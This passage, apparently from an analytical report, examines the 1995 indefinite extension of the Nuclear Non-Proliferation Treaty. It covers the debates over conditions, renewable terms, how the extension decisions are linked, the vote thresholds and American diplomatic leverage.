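Scheinman denied that any of this came at the expense of disarmament. The NPT, he said, was the only treaty that legally bound its parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, and arsenals were already shrinking fast. He opposed timetables because missed deadlines would damage confidence. Grigory Berdennikov, a senior Russian delegate, hoped that permanence would help bring START II, a treaty cutting American and Russian long-range weapons, into force, but it never took effect. Scheinman was right that Article VI would lapse if the treaty did,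 but whether the treaty was causing the cuts is much less clear. Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, attributed them to the end of the Cold War.

The case against conditions is stronger. Nzo had called them a way of terminating the treaty, and a test ban condition could have worked that way. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability*, the test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. The 44 include India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. If the parties had made the NPT's survival depend on a test ban being in force by 2000, those two states could have ended the NPT by not ratifying the ban. This would also have penalised the wrong states, because the non-nuclear states would have lost their neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals.

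### Why Italy and Switzerland changed their position

In 1967 Italy and Switzerland were among the strongest opponents of a treaty without an end date. Italy acknowledged this in its opening statement to the 1995 conference, but said the main danger had since shifted from the arms race between the nuclear powers to the spread of weapons to more countries, and possibly to terrorists.

The end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for keeping a nuclear option open. NATO had not dissolved, as Italy and West Germany had once feared it might, and Germany had used the 1990 treaty on its unification to renew its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The European Union, which included Italy, had made the extension a priority and lobbied for it around the world.

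Governments also had 25 years of evidence about the treaty by 1995. Einhorn explains that the original 25-year term let them see whether the treaty served their interests before deciding its future. Fears that the treaty would hurt civilian industry had probably faded too. European companies had worked under safeguards for two decades, and for a company selling reactors abroad, uncertainty about the treaty was now a bigger risk than the treaty.

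Switzerland told the conference that unconditional, indefinite extension seemed the most suitable option in the circumstances. It was still concerned about the nuclear powers' armaments. It expected the test ban and a ban on producing fissile material to be in force by the 2000 review conference, and it wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to have agreed by then on a timetable for substantial cuts. But this time it made the permanent commitment first and hoped these measures would follow.

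### Permanence with accountability

Canada and South Africa wanted more than a hope that the nuclear-weapon states would disarm. Critics of indefinite extension argued that the non-nuclear states would lose their leverage once the treaty no longer needed renewing. Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, replied that a permanent treaty also made the duty to disarm permanent. Article VI, which sets out that duty, was vague, but the parties could now measure the nuclear-weapon states against the goals in Decision 2. On 11 May Westdal told the conference, "Now, the real, enduring pressure begins." He told Welsh that the non-nuclear states had accepted permanence because they wanted to hold the nuclear-weapon states to Article VI for good.

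Repeated reviews were meant to put pressure on governments. A government that had fallen short of the agreed goals would have to defend itself in public at the next review, and would expect to face the same questions five years later. It could not respond by disputing the goals, because it had accepted them. Goosen said he sought consensus for this reason. A vote might have produced stronger wording, he said, but the text would have lacked force because only consensus could bind everyone to it.

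Indefinite extension had some appeal even for its opponents. Behrouz Moradi, an Iranian delegate, preferred renewable terms but thought the outcome at least stopped the nuclear-weapon states from using the treaty's uncertain future as an excuse for not disarming.

The Canadian Pugwash Group points out that accountability depended on the nuclear-weapon states publishing data precise enough for others to judge their progress. Neither Decision 1 nor Decision 2 required them to report anything. Adolfo Taylhardat, who led Venezuela's delegation until he resigned near the end of the conference, recalled that the nuclear powers had rejected a proposal to use the word "monitor" for the reviews. Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico asked them what they planned to do after the test ban, and they refused to say. He predicted that governments would tire of the extra meetings within a few years. Decision 2 also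 set a date for only one of its disarmament goals, which limited its use as a measure of progress.

States also disagreed about whether a permanent treaty gave the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons. Malaysia warned on 11 May that governments might interpret it that way. China, one of the five, rejected that interpretation at the same meeting, and Algeria said for the record that the main nuclear powers had promised that permanence would not perpetuate their monopoly. Dhanapala said in his closing statement, quoted by du Preez, that the treaty's permanence did not mean "a permanence of unbalanced obligations".

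The treaty's text supports Dhanapala's view but gives the non-nuclear states little reassurance. The extension left Article VI unchanged, so the duty to negotiate disarmament lasts as long as the treaty does. The definition that separates the five nuclear-weapon states from everyone else also remains, and neither provision has a deadline. South Africa has kept to its 1995 position, saying at the 2026 review conference that the extension was meant to let the parties work in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. If that was its purpose, the extension gave nobody a right to keep nuclear weapons for ever. But South Africa (2026) also told the conference's disarmament committee that Article VI was the only article on which the parties had made no substantive progress in five decades. The conference ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

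### How the decisions are linked

Permanence with accountability depends on a link between the extension and the promises that accompanied it. If the extension is legally conditional on those promises, failure to keep them could end it. If the parties simply adopted several texts on the same day, the failure of one does not affect the others. The texts may instead have formed a political bargain, which a government can break without affecting the treaty's legal force.

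Iran took the first view. Its delegate, Mr. Nasseri, told the conference on 11 May that the decisions on principles and reviews were "part and parcel" of the extension, and called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Indonesia's ambassador also spoke of conditions, although he thought them inadequate. The Acronym Institute reports that many have based this argument on the fact that the parties adopted the other two decisions before the extension. Rauf and Johnson (1995) also write, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, that the conference adopted each decision separately. But the official record shows that the parties adopted all three together.

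The wording of Decision 3 is a greater obstacle to Iran's view. In the operative sentence, the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference gives one reason for the extension, that a majority supports it, and one legal basis, Article X.2. It contains no "provided that", no date for reconsidering the extension and no event that would end it. The other two decisions appear only in the preamble, where the parties reaffirm Article VIII.3, the treaty's provision on review conferences, and the need to implement it "in a strengthened manner", and then emphasise the two decisions "to this end". Grammatically, the decisions serve the reviews and do not qualify the extension. Westdal, who had wanted this, praised Dhanapala for devising a "nonconditioning text".

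Rauf, who had been on Canada's delegation, and Johnson do not think the extension was conditional, but they write that the conference adopted all three decisions under Article X.2 and so made them binding on every party. This is hard to accept. Article X.2 empowers a majority to choose only how long the treaty lasts, which is why Graham had argued that a majority could not use it to create new obligations. Decision 1 does not rely on Article X.2 either, and in its opening paragraph the parties refer to Article VIII.3 (1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference*, 1995).

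The extension was legally unconditional, but it was connected to the other two decisions. Berdennikov said that Russia had wanted an unlimited extension without conditions "and that is exactly what happened". However, the parties mentioned the other decisions in the text of the extension, and South Africa had based its support for permanence on them. Scheinman, speaking for the government that had most wanted an unconditional extension, also called the result a package.

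Rauf and Johnson describe the permanent extension and the new commitments as "interlinked but not conditional", which fits the evidence best. Goosen explained that this was deliberate, because amending the treaty was too difficult and the commitments had to be politically binding instead. A nuclear-weapon state that ignores them breaks its word to governments that accepted a permanent treaty partly in return for them, but it does not break the treaty, and the other parties remain bound by it.

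Political commitments can still have some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. A non-nuclear state could therefore argue that Decision 2 helps define what negotiating "in good faith" requires. The Non-Aligned states went further at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference. According to the United Nations summary record, they listed Decision 2 alongside Article VI as a source of the nuclear-weapon states' disarmament obligations. That position is harder to defend because Decision 2 is worded mostly with "should".

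### The standing of the Middle East resolution

The resolution on the Middle East may have the strongest political link to the extension, although its formal link is the weakest, since Decision 3 does not mention it and the parties adopted it separately. Berdennikov avoided the word "condition" but said that some countries, especially in the Middle East, had needed the resolution to go along with the rest. Mohamed Shaker, by then one of Egypt's delegates, told Welsh that the resolution and the three decisions "form one unit". Scheinman called the resolution the fourth document in the package. Thirty years later Andrey Belousov, a Russian diplomat in Geneva, went further than Berdennikov, telling the PIR Center that a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East had been one of the non-nuclear states' conditions for the extension.

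The Arab states hold that the resolution remains valid until its goals are achieved, and the other parties accepted this in the final documents of the 2000 and 2010 review conferences. In 2010 the parties also agreed that the resolution was part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote. But they did not agree that the extension would lapse if the zone never came about, so the resolution is a lasting promise rather than a condition of the extension. Some Arab officials do not want to use it against the treaty. Hamad Alkaabi, an ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, accepts that the extension was linked to the zone but argues that slow progress towards it should not diminish the treaty's role.

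### What a party could do about broken promises

A party that believes the others have ignored the 1995 promises cannot reopen the extension, because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference, which has already taken place. Restoring an end date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block.

The aggrieved party can object at the review conferences and block a final document, but it then loses whatever it had gained in the draft. It can also withhold cooperation elsewhere. Einhorn observes that some non-nuclear states have tried to recover their lost leverage by refusing stronger measures against proliferation until the nuclear-weapon states do more. One such measure is the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Nabil Fahmi, a former Egyptian foreign minister who considers the indefinite extension a big mistake, says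 Egypt has refused to ratify the test ban because of the extension's consequences. These refusals put some pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, but they also weaken inspections and the test ban, which many non-nuclear states want for their own protection.

The Canadian Pugwash Group suggests that disaffected governments might shift their support to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons outright. They can join it without leaving the NPT, but it does not bind the nuclear-weapon states, because none of them has joined.

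Du Preez fears that some states may come to consider withdrawal as a last resort. A broken political promise does not in itself meet the test for withdrawal in Article X.1, and a withdrawing state would have to explain its decision to the Security Council, whose permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states.

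## The case for fixed terms that must be renewed

The governments that opposed permanence in 1995 foresaw that a party with a grievance about disarmament could do little under a permanent treaty. Few of them wanted the treaty to end. Most wanted it to run for successive terms, so that the parties would regularly reconsider whether to continue it.

### An end date as leverage

Once a non-nuclear state has joined the treaty and renounced nuclear weapons, it has little left to withhold from the nuclear-weapon states. The extension decision was an exception, because the nuclear-weapon states had no veto over it and held only five of the 90 votes needed for any extension.

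Reviews had not given the non-nuclear states the same leverage. Indonesia's delegate described the earlier reviews in a speech on 18 April 1995, summarised in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995). At the 1975 review, the non-nuclear states asked for a test ban, a timetable for arms control and assurances that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. The depositaries and their allies refused. In 1985 the depositaries cited the reopening of talks on intermediate-range weapons as proof of good faith, although arsenals had grown. In 1990 the parties could not agree on ending the arms race. This is one side's account, but after four reviews there was still no test ban.

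The Acronym Institute lists several offers that the nuclear-weapon states made in the weeks before the 1995 conference. On 4 April Britain announced that it would withdraw its WE-177 free-fall bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later Britain, France, Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed Article VI. The British and French concession on safety tests and the Security Council resolution on assurances also came in the first half of April. A supporter of renewable terms could reasonably expect more concessions before each later deadline, though they might be smaller, since in 1995 the nuclear-weapon states were seeking a permanent treaty and not another 25 years. After a permanent extension, those states would have no further extension to gain by making concessions.

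Spain replied that the best way to achieve disarmament was to keep Article VI in force indefinitely. The Netherlands warned that doubts about the treaty's future could make the nuclear-weapon states less willing to cut their arsenals. Spain was right that the duty would survive, but opponents complained that nobody could enforce it. Even Bangladesh, which supported permanence, said that the loss of leverage "should not be lightly discounted", according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995).

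Opponents also argued that a permanent treaty would leave a dissatisfied state no option but to withdraw. Down To Earth's *Trampling opposition, the nuclear armed nations succeeded in extending the NPT* reports their fear that a state outside the treaty might then build nuclear weapons. Periodic decisions on renewal would have let dissatisfied states press their case together from inside the treaty. But their strongest sanction, refusing to renew, would also have released every other non-nuclear state from its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

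Some campaigners wanted to go further and make each extension depend on progress towards disarmament. *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect* (Krieger, 2019) reprints part of a paper that Krieger, who led the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, and a Dutch colleague, Bas Bruyne, handed out to delegates. Krieger argued that the treaty made sense "only as an interim agreement". He reasoned that if the nuclear-weapon states carried out Article VI, the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would disappear, and so would the need for a treaty built on it. He concluded that an indefinite extension could not be justified under any conditions. That conclusion goes too far, because a world without nuclear weapons would still need a rule against building new ones. Krieger also saw the nuclear-weapon states' campaign for permanence as a possible sign that they were satisfied with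 the status quo and did not intend to negotiate disarmament as they had promised.

### The five options on Goosen's chart

The chart that Peter Goosen showed Thabo Mbeki in Pretoria listed five ways to extend the treaty. Each needed the support of a majority of the parties in 1995, but they differed in what would happen when a term ended. Diplomats called two of them "red light" and "green light" extensions. Writers have applied these labels to different options, so describing what each option does is safer.

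| Form of extension | Who needs a majority when a term ends | Default outcome if nobody has one | Does Article X.2 allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Nobody, because no term ends | The treaty continues | Yes, expressly |
| One final fixed period | Nobody, because there is no further vote | The treaty ends | Yes, expressly |
| Successive periods with automatic renewal | Those who want to end the treaty | A new term begins | Arguably, but the text provides for no later vote |
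| Successive periods renewed by vote | Those who want to keep the treaty | The treaty ends | Arguably, but the text provides for no later vote |
| Periods tied to conditions | Unsettled, though review conferences would set and check the conditions | Unsettled, though unmet conditions could end the treaty | Doubtful if the conditions add new obligations |

The default outcome matters most when many governments abstain or stay away. Suppose 80 of 178 parties vote to continue the treaty, 60 vote to end it and 38 do not vote. Neither side has the 90 votes needed for a majority of the parties. A new term begins if renewal is automatic, but the treaty ends if renewal requires a majority vote, even though more governments voted to keep it than to end it.

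In December 1994, South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser examined the legal position in its *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT*. The lawyers saw no legal difficulty with indefinite extension. They also considered a single fixed period clearly lawful, but warned that the treaty would end automatically when the period did. Some people thought Article X.2 could then revive and allow the parties to choose again among all the options. The lawyers considered this "too broad an interpretation" because the article provides for only one extension conference.

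The harder question was what the drafters had meant by "periods". Unless something happens between terms, four consecutive five-year terms are the same as one 20-year term, and an endless series of terms is the same as an indefinite extension. The lawyers assumed that the drafters had intended three different options, so they concluded that the parties must decide before each new term whether to continue. Since there could be no second extension conference, the parties would make that decision at a review conference near the end of each term.

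This decision could take two forms. Under what the lawyers called a "negative" mechanism, each term would follow the last unless the parties decided to stop. Under a "positive" one, the treaty would continue only if a majority voted for another term. The lawyers thought the choice between the two was more political than legal.

The reasoning has weak points. Drafters often write "period or periods" to cover the singular and the plural, without intending a separate procedure for each. The lawyers also denied that a second extension conference was possible but accepted that a review conference could make the same decision, although Article VIII.3 gives review conferences only the task of examining how the treaty is working. To support the positive mechanism, they quoted Article X.2 as letting the parties decide "whether the Treaty shall continue in force", but left out the next word, "indefinitely".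 The full phrase describes a choice about the treaty's length and doesn't support a vote on whether it should continue at all.

The lawyers' partial answer to such doubts was that if all the parties accepted the interpretation and acted on it, their practice would become a guide to the treaty's meaning under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But these governments could not even agree on whether to hold a secret ballot. Without agreement on the interpretation, a state could later have disputed a renewal decision. This would have been worse under renewal by vote, because governments would have been unsure whether the treaty was still in force. Under automatic renewal, the dispute would have been about the parties' power to end the treaty.

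Attaching conditions to the extension was also a problem because, as Graham had pointed out, a majority could not use Article X.2 to add new obligations. On 18 April, Indonesia suggested putting the disarmament measures either in the extension decision or in separate binding agreements. Separate agreements would have avoided Graham's objection, but only if the nuclear-weapon states were willing to sign them.

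### What governments proposed

Du Preez writes that by September 1994 two versions of a rolling 25-year extension had emerged from the Non-Aligned Movement, one with a vote between terms and one without. Early in 1995 some governments supported periods as short as five years. His own memorandum, which was not adopted, proposed renewal by vote every 15 years. The first decision would have come in 2010, ten years earlier than under a 25-year term. More frequent votes would have given the non-nuclear states leverage more often, but would also have exposed them more often to the risk of losing the treaty.

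On 24 January 1995, at the last preparatory session, Venezuela proposed extending the treaty for one further period of 25 years, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995). Reviews would take place every five years, and a second extension conference at the end of the period would choose again under Article X.2. Adolfo Taylhardat, who presented the plan, hoped it would reconcile the two camps. But it depended on a reading of the article that the South African lawyers had rejected. If they were right, the plan would have ended the treaty in 2020.

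Nigeria suggested a series of renewable fixed periods, based on a "reasonable and practical timetable" for disarmament. Ecuador also favoured successive periods, which it thought would let the parties adapt the treaty to changing circumstances. Uganda wanted to tie each extension explicitly to progress on disarmament, beginning with a test ban. It said the real threat to the treaty was the lack of commitment to disarmament, not its members' right to review it. Iran would accept indefinite extension only after the parties had carried out all their obligations, and until then wanted an extension with close periodic scrutiny.

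Indonesia told the same meeting that the original 25-year limit was meant to link the treaty's duration to progress in disarmament. This is only partly true, because the European governments that obtained the limit were also thinking of their industries and their own nuclear options. By April, Indonesia had settled on successive periods as a compromise between permanence and a single term. China was open to permanence or successive periods, but insisted that each period last at least 25 years.

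Of the three drafts submitted by the 5 May deadline, only Indonesia's provided for successive terms. None provided for a single final term or set conditions for renewal. Indonesia's draft eventually had 14 sponsors. The United Nations' *Final Document Part II* (1995) lists the other sponsors as North Korea, Ghana, Iran, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Myanmar, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Thailand, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Malaysia said that the draft "would have in effect provided indefinite extension". That description fits automatic renewal much better than renewal by vote.

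The sponsors of Canada's draft included Venezuela and Ecuador, which in January had argued for fixed periods. The Acronym Institute reports that Taylhardat and Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico came under personal pressure as their governments moved towards the American position. Mexico was also in a currency crisis and needed American help. The list of sponsors therefore shows what governments were prepared to sign, but it is an uncertain guide to what they would have chosen freely.

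Marín Bosch objected on disarmament grounds. Onderco cites him for the point that opponents of the extension were less concerned with whether the treaty had stopped the spread of nuclear weapons than with whether it had brought their abolition closer. His government took a more hopeful position. After the conference adopted the extension, its representative said the decision did not perpetuate the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, because the parties had reaffirmed the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons.

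### The risk to their own security

Supporters of permanence argued that fixed terms endangered a treaty that protected everyone. Japan's foreign minister, Yohei Kono, told the conference that extending it for fixed periods "meant the possibility of its being terminated", in the words of the United Nations summary. This was a fair objection to a single term, and many advocates of renewable terms agreed with it. Indonesia rejected a single term because the treaty would eventually expire. Ecuador warned that some states would use a single term to plan for acquiring nuclear weapons afterwards, which is the danger that Einhorn describes. Du Preez's memorandum also opposed any extension that would not allow the treaty to last forever.

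Most of these governments wanted a treaty that could last for ever but would come up for renewal at intervals. After losing the argument, Malaysia and Nigeria promised to keep supporting the treaty. Libya, however, told the conference that it opposed any extension while Israel remained outside the treaty and the nuclear-weapon states failed to keep their commitments.

Even so, the case for renewable terms had a difficulty, because the non-nuclear states, as the Acronym Institute observed, "simultaneously wanted and feared" the power to bring the treaty down. Renewal by vote would have given them more of that power, since the nuclear-weapon states would have had to win a majority at the end of every term, with every absent government counting against them. But the treaty could also have ended because too few governments attended, or because they agreed on renewal but disagreed about the terms.

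Automatic renewal largely removed this danger, but it also removed much of the leverage. To stop a new term, disappointed governments would have had to persuade a majority to end a treaty that most of them valued. The nuclear-weapon states therefore had less to fear from the end of a term, even if they believed the threat. If Malaysia described Indonesia's draft accurately, its sponsors had chosen this safer design and could say with some justification that they were not gambling with the treaty.

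Automatic renewal would still have had some value as pressure. Malaysia said it would give the parties "a legal basis to continue to review" how the nuclear-weapon states were carrying out Article VI. The review conferences already provided such a basis, but a renewal date would also have given the parties an occasion to respond to a poor record with a decision on the treaty itself. That might have led the nuclear-weapon states to take Article VI more seriously, even if a vote to end the treaty was unlikely.

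### Dissent after the adoption

Twelve more delegations explained their positions to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference on the afternoon of 11 May. Several of the objectors said they had let the decision pass out of deference to the majority. Nigeria said it could not stand in the way of the states that had chosen indefinite extension, but asked them to respect its dissent. Jordan still thought Indonesia's draft was the best solution. Kenya, which had signed none of the drafts, had hoped for consensus on renewable 25-year terms but was content with indefinite extension as part of a package.

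The most common complaint about permanence itself was the loss of leverage. Indonesia said that the decision "will remove the sense of urgency from the obligations under article VI". Nigeria said much the same, and added that permanence postponed the elimination of nuclear weapons to a remote future. Syria's main grievance was Israel's absence from the treaty. But it gave perhaps the most exact statement of what the opponents thought they had lost, saying that the treaty's shortcomings would now be remedied "entirely through the good faith" of the nuclear-weapon states.

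Malaysia called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. It said that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads in 1995, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had grown from 400 warheads to almost 1,200. These figures support the charge that Article VI had not reduced the number of weapons in 25 years. But they compare only 1970 with 1995, so they leave out the dismantling that the United States and Russia had already begun by 1995. They also weaken the opponents' case for fixed terms, since the arsenals had grown while the treaty had an end date.

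Tanzania regretted that the conference had given more attention to the extension than to the review, and said that governments could now carry out the treaty "selectively and on an indefinite basis". Negotiations on the final review declaration were still under way when Tanzania spoke, and they failed the next day. The non-nuclear states had made the treaty permanent without an agreement among the parties on how well anyone had kept it.

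Some critics objected to how the conference had reached its decision. Malaysia said that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria believed that several other governments privately agreed with it. Iraq, whose secret weapons programme had recently been exposed, complained of "the tyranny of the majority". Neither Malaysia nor Nigeria named the governments it had in mind, and an unofficial tally in *General Debate Concludes at NPT Extension Conference* (1995) had counted 103 states in favour of indefinite extension by late April.

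Even governments that had signed Canada's draft had misgivings. The Philippines said it had always considered indefinite extension the best option, "but not at any price", and that the price had turned out a bit high. It called the decisions on reviews and principles "sugar-coating" to make permanence easier to accept. In its view, the conference could have specified how and when the nuclear-weapon states would carry out Article VI.

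Belize, which also supported permanence, took the unusual view that the other parties had made the nuclear-weapon states trustees of global security and could revoke the trust if the trustees broke its terms, including the commitments in Decision 2. Under renewable terms, a majority of the parties could have done something close to this at the end of each term, but the permanent treaty has no procedure for it.

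## Whether non-nuclear states could have withheld extension

Opponents of indefinite extension complained that the non-nuclear states had given up their leverage on 11 May 1995. How much leverage they had depends on whether enough governments would have refused to extend the treaty, and on what would have happened to it if they had refused.

### The majority required

Sources give the number of parties in 1995 as 175, 178 or 179. The *Final Document* of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference lists 175 participating states. The treaty had 178 parties, three of which did not attend, according to the Acronym Institute's *Executive Summary* (1995). Rauf and Johnson, writing a few months later, count 179. The extra party was probably Chile, which had attended as an observer. According to the French record of the closing session (United Nations, 1995), Chile had just completed the parliamentary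 step that allowed it to join.

Permanent extension needed 90 votes, a majority of all 178 parties, whether present or not. (Du Preez sets the threshold at 89, which is one too few.) Three parties were absent, so at least 86 of the 175 governments present would have had to abstain or vote for something else to block it. The nuclear-weapon states had only five votes, so the non-nuclear states could certainly have blocked permanent extension if enough of them had wanted to.

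Estimates of how many states supported indefinite extension differ widely. Of the 116 governments that spoke in the general debate, Rauf and Johnson count about 80 that backed it "in one way or another". Ten opposed it, seven of them Arab states, another seven supported alternatives, and the rest were uncommitted. Du Preez reports a lower count by two campaign groups, the Campaign for the NPT and Krieger's Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which went through the delegations' statements. They found between 63 and 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, and about 92 that favoured alternatives or were undecided.

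Much of the gap probably comes from the word "unconditional". If a government wanted a permanent treaty with disarmament goals attached, Rauf and Johnson would count it as a supporter, but the campaigners might not. If all 92 governments in the campaigners' other group had held out, only 86 parties would have remained, too few to make the treaty permanent. But some of those 92 were undecided, and the supporters of permanence were working hard to win them over.

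Public support for indefinite extension grew quickly. In January 1995 only 16 governments publicly supported it, Westdal told Welsh. Canada's list of co-sponsors opened on 19 April and had 65 names by 1 May, 90 on 4 May and 103 by the deadline on 5 May. The Philippines joined from the floor when Canada introduced the draft, and by 11 May there were 111 sponsors.

Until the beginning of May, a coalition could in theory have blocked indefinite extension. After that, it would have needed governments that had sponsored the proposal to vote against it. By 11 May, at least 22 of the 111 sponsors would have had to change sides, and probably more, since some other governments would have voted for the proposal too. South Africa supported indefinite extension but stayed off the list of sponsors so that it could mediate, and Westdal believed that several Arab and African governments stayed off it only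 out of respect for Egypt and South Africa.

### Why signatures might not have become votes

Du Preez thinks many sponsors of indefinite extension would have voted against it. He writes that diplomats from some Non-Aligned countries privately admitted signing without instructions from their capitals. In his view, most of the movement's members would have chosen 25-year terms or the renewal by vote that South Africa's lawyers had described. He also argues that governments could sign freely because Canada did not publish the list.

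The point about secrecy is wrong for the last week of the conference. Rauf and Johnson recall that the names of the sponsors of Canada's proposal for indefinite extension were read out in a plenary session on 5 May, and the *Final Document* lists them all. After that, a sponsor that voted against indefinite extension in an open ballot would have publicly contradicted itself.

The lack of instructions is a better reason for doubt, because a foreign ministry could have disowned a signature it had never authorised. Canada and its partners prepared for this by checking whether each sponsor's credentials were in order for a vote and by calling all the sponsors together on 10 May and again on the morning of 11 May. More than 90 delegations came each time, and by then most of their governments had had nearly a week to object. Rauf served on the Canadian delegation and du Preez on the South African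 one, so neither is a neutral witness. Still, attendance at two meetings is firmer evidence than private remarks that du Preez recalled three decades later.

Opponents of indefinite extension had a better chance in a secret ballot, and both sides acted as if they knew it. US Vice President Al Gore argued in his speech to the conference that secrecy was undemocratic. The Acronym Institute reports that Russia wanted to hold up all the rules of procedure until delegates settled the voting rule, but that most other northern governments talked it out of this. The delay would have kept the conference from starting work. When some Non-Aligned delegates proposed a vote on whether the ballot should be secret, the northern states refused because they were not sure of winning.

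Their refusal to hold a secret ballot suggests that they thought some of their support depended on governments voting openly, but it does not show that 22 sponsors would have deserted. The Acronym Institute regarded the demand for secrecy mainly as a protest against pressure, and pointed out that open voting is normal at the United Nations. Malaysia said afterwards that a secret ballot would have changed the outcome, but it had an obvious reason to think so.

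Indonesia's draft for renewable terms, which had 14 sponsors, also needed 90 votes, so defeating permanence would not have been enough to get it adopted. In the talks just before the conference, delegates had argued at length about whether to drop the least popular proposal after the first ballot or the second. They expected rolling 25-year terms to be many governments' second choice, and dropping a proposal early could have eliminated that option before those governments switched to it. If supporters of permanence had refused to switch, the conference could have ended without a majority for any proposal.

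### If the conference had failed to decide

Article X.2 does not specify what happens if the parties fail to decide on an extension. In 1989 Graham, who four years later became the US official in charge of the campaign for extension, argued that the treaty would stay in force until the parties agreed otherwise. If he was right, a blocking coalition could have prevented a decision to make the treaty permanent, but the treaty would have stayed in force. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, conclude that governments resisting permanence would have angered the United States and gained nothing.

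The article's wording gives some support to each side. The parties were to decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely", and no sentence provides for it to end. But the alternative was to extend it for an "additional" period, which implies that a first period was about to run out. Some parties did believe this. Algeria, which had joined only a few months before the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, told the conference that it had done so when the treaty's validity "was nearing expiration".

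Nobody had the authority to settle the question quickly. Each government would have acted on its own reading, and one that wanted nuclear weapons could have announced that the treaty had lapsed, avoiding the withdrawal clause. Graham's reading may have been legally stronger, but it could have kept the treaty intact only if other governments accepted it.

Washington does not seem to have relied on the treaty surviving a failed conference either. If American officials had been certain that it would, they would have had less reason to spend two years collecting votes. They may still have wanted to avoid years of legal doubt about the treaty, so the size of their campaign is only weak evidence that they feared its collapse. But the campaign is hard to reconcile with the idea that a failure to decide would have done them no harm.

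### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the default outcome matters so much. Suppose the nuclear-weapon states would lose 10 units if the treaty collapsed, and the non-nuclear states would lose 6. The non-nuclear states threaten to refuse extension unless they get a concession on disarmament, from which they would gain 4 units and the nuclear-weapon states would lose 3.

The expected cost of a refusal is the cost of collapse multiplied by the chance that the refusal leads to it.

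| Risk that refusal leads to collapse | Expected loss, nuclear-weapon states | Expected loss, non-nuclear states | Cheaper course for the nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2.4 | Concede, at a cost of 3 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.8 | Neither, as both cost 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.6 | Refuse the concession |

At a 40% risk, the nuclear-weapon states should concede, because they would give up 3 to avoid an expected loss of 4. At 10% they should refuse, because the expected loss is only 1, which is less than the concession. Both sides have the same interests in the two cases and differ only in what they expect to happen to the treaty if the conference reaches no decision. Graham maintained that the treaty would continue, so he was in effect arguing that the risk was low. If other governments believed him, the non-nuclear states had little leverage.

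The table assumes that the nuclear-weapon states believe the threat. They have some reason to doubt it, since at a 40% risk the non-nuclear states would expect to lose 2.4 by carrying it out. If the nuclear-weapon states saw only a 50% chance that the others would carry it out, their own expected loss would fall from 4 to 2, and they should refuse. The concession would be worth making only if they put that chance above 75%. At a 10% risk, they should refuse even if they were certain that the others would carry out the threat.

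Even a low risk gives the non-nuclear states some leverage. At a 10% risk, the nuclear-weapon states would still gain by accepting any concession that reduced their payoff by less than 1. This resembles what they did in 1995, when the only disarmament deadline they accepted was for the test ban they were already negotiating. Just after the decision, *The Washington Post*, which Craig and colleagues quote, judged that the United States had given up "surprisingly little". The concessions are evidence that the non-nuclear states had some leverage, but not that they had much.

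The example also treats more than 170 non-nuclear states as one bargainer, but each government decided for itself. A small country that held out was unlikely to change the result, yet it alone would suffer if it offended Washington. Each such government could therefore sensibly sign Canada's list, even if all of them together would have gained by waiting. Only a common position could have solved this problem, and the Non-Aligned Movement failed to agree on one at Bandung.

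### American power

Craig and colleagues attribute the result to American dominance after the Soviet collapse. During the Cold War, the superpowers had to treat non-aligned governments with some care, since a government under too much pressure from one could turn to the other. By 1995 there was no rival superpower to turn to. In the same years, the spread of nuclear weapons became a much larger concern in Washington, because a small nuclear arsenal was one of the few things that could deter American conventional forces. The United States therefore had more reason to make the treaty permanent, and more power to do so, than when it negotiated the treaty in the 1960s.

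The choice of New York is one of their better pieces of evidence. All the earlier review conferences had met in Geneva. Only 84 of the 140 parties attended in 1990. Extension required a majority of all parties, which was then 71, so at that turnout 14 governments could have blocked it. In 1995, blocking it would have taken 86. ACDA proposed the move, arguing that more countries had permanent missions in New York, and the first preparatory meeting accepted it in May 1993. American officials expected most of the absent states to support them if they attended.

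Washington also encouraged small Pacific states to join the treaty, and the US Department of Energy paid for Palau's representative to fly to the conference. Only part of the extra attendance was due to the venue, since the 1995 conference was far more important than an ordinary review and more governments would probably have gone even if it had been held in Geneva. But the United States had correctly identified absences as the greatest threat to its goal and had found a simple way to reduce them.

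The size and rank of the American delegation support the same conclusion. It had 12 members at the 1975 review conference, 19 in 1980, 25 in 1985 and 58 in 1995, when Gore formally led it. Assistant secretaries of state for the Middle East, South Asia, Latin America and Africa travelled to New York to lobby delegates from their regions. One US official boasted that the work done there had "helped to kill the NAM" (the Non-Aligned Movement).

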